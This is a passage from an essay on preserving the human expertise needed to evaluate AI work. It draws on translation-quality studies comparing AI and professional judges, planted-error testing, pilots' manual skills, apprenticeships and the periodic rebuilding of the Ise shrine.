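The judges without translation training were native Russian speakers with very good English. Once again, they missed serious errors that professionals caught, though the gap was modest when they could compare two versions. The WMT annotators marked so few errors that many of their comparisons were presumably ties, which would explain a score below a half.

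The AI judge found more of the serious errors than the professional did, raised no more false alarms, and cost about a twentieth as much. It was worse at weighing up the errors to decide which translation was better overall, though it matched the professionals when ranking accuracy and fluency separately. Because the linguists' marks were the standard, an error that only the AI flagged counted against it, so the test cannot show whether it detected more than any of them.

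This judge also relied on experts for its examples. Professional linguists worked together on translations of eight short texts until they agreed on the errors, and the AI received some of these as a guide. When Popov and colleagues instead used examples based on the WMT annotators' marks, a simpler version of the judge did slightly worse than with no examples. A small amount of careful expert work was more useful than a larger amount of hurried work, which is encouraging for a trade with few experts left.

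In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), Almaghout, Federmann and Gao tested AI judges on a much wider range of languages and concluded that both people and AI are unreliable in most settings. The measure below, from 0 to 1, shows how much two sets of marks on the same translations overlapped.

| Errors marked | Two human raters | AI and human rater |
|---|---|---|
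| Major | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |

Part of the disagreement between the two papers probably comes from the models. Almaghout and colleagues used four that were older or cheaper, with little or no step-by-step reasoning, while Popov and colleagues' best judge combined the verdicts of three stronger ones. The weakness on minor errors still matters because, as Almaghout and colleagues point out, the best translation systems now make few major errors, so minor ones increasingly determine which system is better.

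*Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) gives a small warning of the same kind. Scoring software trained on GPT-4o's error marks performed about as well overall as software trained on human marks. But among Chinese-to-English translations that people considered nearly perfect, the GPT-4o-trained software had a slight tendency to give better translations lower scores. The software trained on human marks did no better than chance on these translations, so neither could tell good from excellent.

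The third paper, *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026), deals with a kind of quality that is hard to see. It studies the subtitles of five Soviet comedies whose best lines Russians still quote. The researchers took 71 passages from online polls in which hundreds of fans had voted for their favourite lines. AI models searching the web found most of these passages, but not all.

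An AI judge that read the whole film did not agree with people about how well those passages had been translated, because the passages are such a small part of a film. If 11 of a film's 1,100 lines are famous, a translation that ruins only those 11 still gets 99 per cent of the lines right. The AI judge's verdicts did follow people's when it received the list of passages, approved translations and a short explanation of each passage that a human expert had validated.

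The same explanations improved the translations. In one film, a kindly kindergarten director playing a wolf introduces himself in rhyme. Opus 5.5 first translated the line accurately but without rhyme. After it was told why the line was famous, it made the wolf "so grim and gruff" and ended with "Oh, I know my stuff!" The approved human translation does not rhyme, because its translators, who also judged the AI's output, had not found a rhyme that kept the joke. Opus 5.5 found one only after a person had confirmed what to look for.

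These results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. AI judges do well at finding faults in a sentence that anyone can see should be checked, but worse when they must identify which sentence matters or when the remaining faults are slight. Whoever writes the explanations and settles the examples still needs expert judgement, though perhaps for dozens of passages instead of thousands.

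Outside translation, most of the evidence on AI judges is about how often they agree with human experts. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a similarly small difference for business cases, but human graders working from the same material wrote marking schemes that differed by 3.6 items on an average of 10.7, and a standard that loose is easy to agree with. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of office work such as credit memos and appeal letters, has its AI judge inspect the work itself as well as the finished answer, which should make the judge harder to fool with a confident summary.

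### Reference collections

The easiest way to keep a standard is to store good work before the standard slips. The specification for Fogbank preserved the standard for a material that nobody remembered how to make. A collection of translations, marked by professionals and dated before AI came into general use, would let later judges compare their assessments with earlier ones.

At the usual rate of about a dollar per segment for three raters, marking 10,000 segments would cost about $10,000, which is little by industry standards. But the old work can't be bought later. For example, Robyn Speer stopped updating her widely used record of word frequencies in 2024 because AI text had filled the web, and the version from before then is now the only clean one.

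AI evaluation already uses fixed collections of professional work, including the analysts' workbooks and old WMT translations. Keeping them specifically to check whether human judges have changed is still only a proposal. Part of such a collection would have to stay secret, since a model trained on the marks can repeat them. Jaffe and Sherburn withhold their tasks for that reason. A collection also cannot test judges on kinds of work invented after it closed.

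### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work, using software that occasionally adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. This is partly to keep screeners alert for something they almost never see. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment that imitated baggage screening, in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Editors of machine translation face a similar problem as serious errors become rarer.

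AI evaluations already use planted errors, though mostly for other purposes. Microsoft's translation researchers used damaged sentences to catch inattentive crowd workers. Cognition has each FrontierCode task's author imitate a lazy programmer and try to get a bad solution past the grading. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI had contractors hide bugs in code, then tested who could find them. People working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

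Using planted errors to test whether the same specialists still catch what they used to, years later, would be a new use of the method. A fall from 80 per cent caught to 60 per cent can be clearly distinguished from chance if the specialist faced 100 planted errors in each test, but not if they faced 20. At an hour per item and $119 an hour, 100 items would cost $11,900 per specialist, but the true cost would usually be lower because most errors take far less than an hour to check. The method can only test for errors that somebody already knows how to plant.

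### Practice without AI

Airline pilots face the same problem of supervising a machine that usually does the job well. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to encourage their pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed, but a later study suggests that other skills need practice more. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various aids. The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising that an instrument had failed.

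Those are the skills closest to an evaluator's. The study also found that pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation was on did better, so people may be able to practise without doing the whole job by hand. For instance, an editor might translate a difficult sentence before looking at the machine's version.

In AI evaluation, regular practice without AI is only a proposal. TasteVal banned AI help only during the test. If a specialist at $119 an hour worked without AI for half a day each week, that would take about 190 hours a year and cost about $23,000. The employer would recover some of that cost because the specialist would still produce work, only more slowly. The colonoscopy studies don't establish how much skill such practice would preserve. Somebody would also have to check that specialists weren't using AI, since some programmers used it when told not to.

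### Paid apprenticeships

Practice maintains the skills of people who can already judge AI output, but it does not replace them when they retire. In medicine, the US government explicitly funds the training of replacements. The Government Accountability Office found that it spent $14.5 billion in 2015 on training newly qualified doctors in hospitals. The rationale is that the public benefits from these doctors, but no single hospital would pay to train them.

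Evaluators would cost much less because the world needs fewer of them. Suppose a field needs 300 and each serves for 20 years, so 15 must be replaced every year. If one apprentice in three becomes a good judge, the field has to take on 45 a year. With five years' training, there would be 225 apprentices at a time. At $80,000 each per year, they would cost $18 million a year, before subtracting the value of any useful work they did. A single AI developer could afford that, but nobody volunteers because rivals could hire the graduates.

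No AI evaluation project described here trains beginners in a profession, so this too is a proposal. A cheaper version would fit into existing work. In GDPval, each model produced three pieces for each of the 220 tasks, or 660 in all, and three experts graded each piece. A beginner could grade the same pieces and then read the experts' reasons. At an hour per piece and $30 an hour, this would cost about $20,000 per model. The beginner would get about four months of full-time feedback on judging the work, though not on doing it. Measuring how much the beginner learned would be a useful experiment.

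### Making things again on purpose

The most expensive method is to keep making something so that people still know how. The Ise shrine in Japan has long been the standard example. About every 20 years, carpenters rebuild its main wooden buildings beside the old ones, and craftsmen remake the treasures kept inside. The custom began in 690. The interval is short enough for a carpenter to help as a beginner, lead the work at the next rebuilding and advise at the one after. The 2013 rebuilding cost roughly 55 billion yen, and preparations for the next, due in 2033, began in 2025.

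The custom has failed once, during a long period of civil war, when the inner shrine was not rebuilt between 1462 and 1585, a gap far longer than any carpenter's career. The work still resumed, presumably because people had kept building other things in wood, as the jamdani weavers near Dhaka had kept weaving.

AI evaluators redo work only on a small scale and for a different reason. Cognition's researchers solve a random sample of the FrontierCode tasks themselves to make sure that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. WMT, by contrast, plans to do without human reference translations for many languages. Redoing work to preserve expertise would not be very expensive. At seven hours each, professionals would need 9,240 hours to redo all 1,320 GDPval tasks without AI. This would cost about $1.1 million at TasteVal's rate, which is probably higher than what most of those occupations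 earn. Repeating this every few years would give each generation of judges recent human work to compare with AI output, and would give some of them practice in producing such work.
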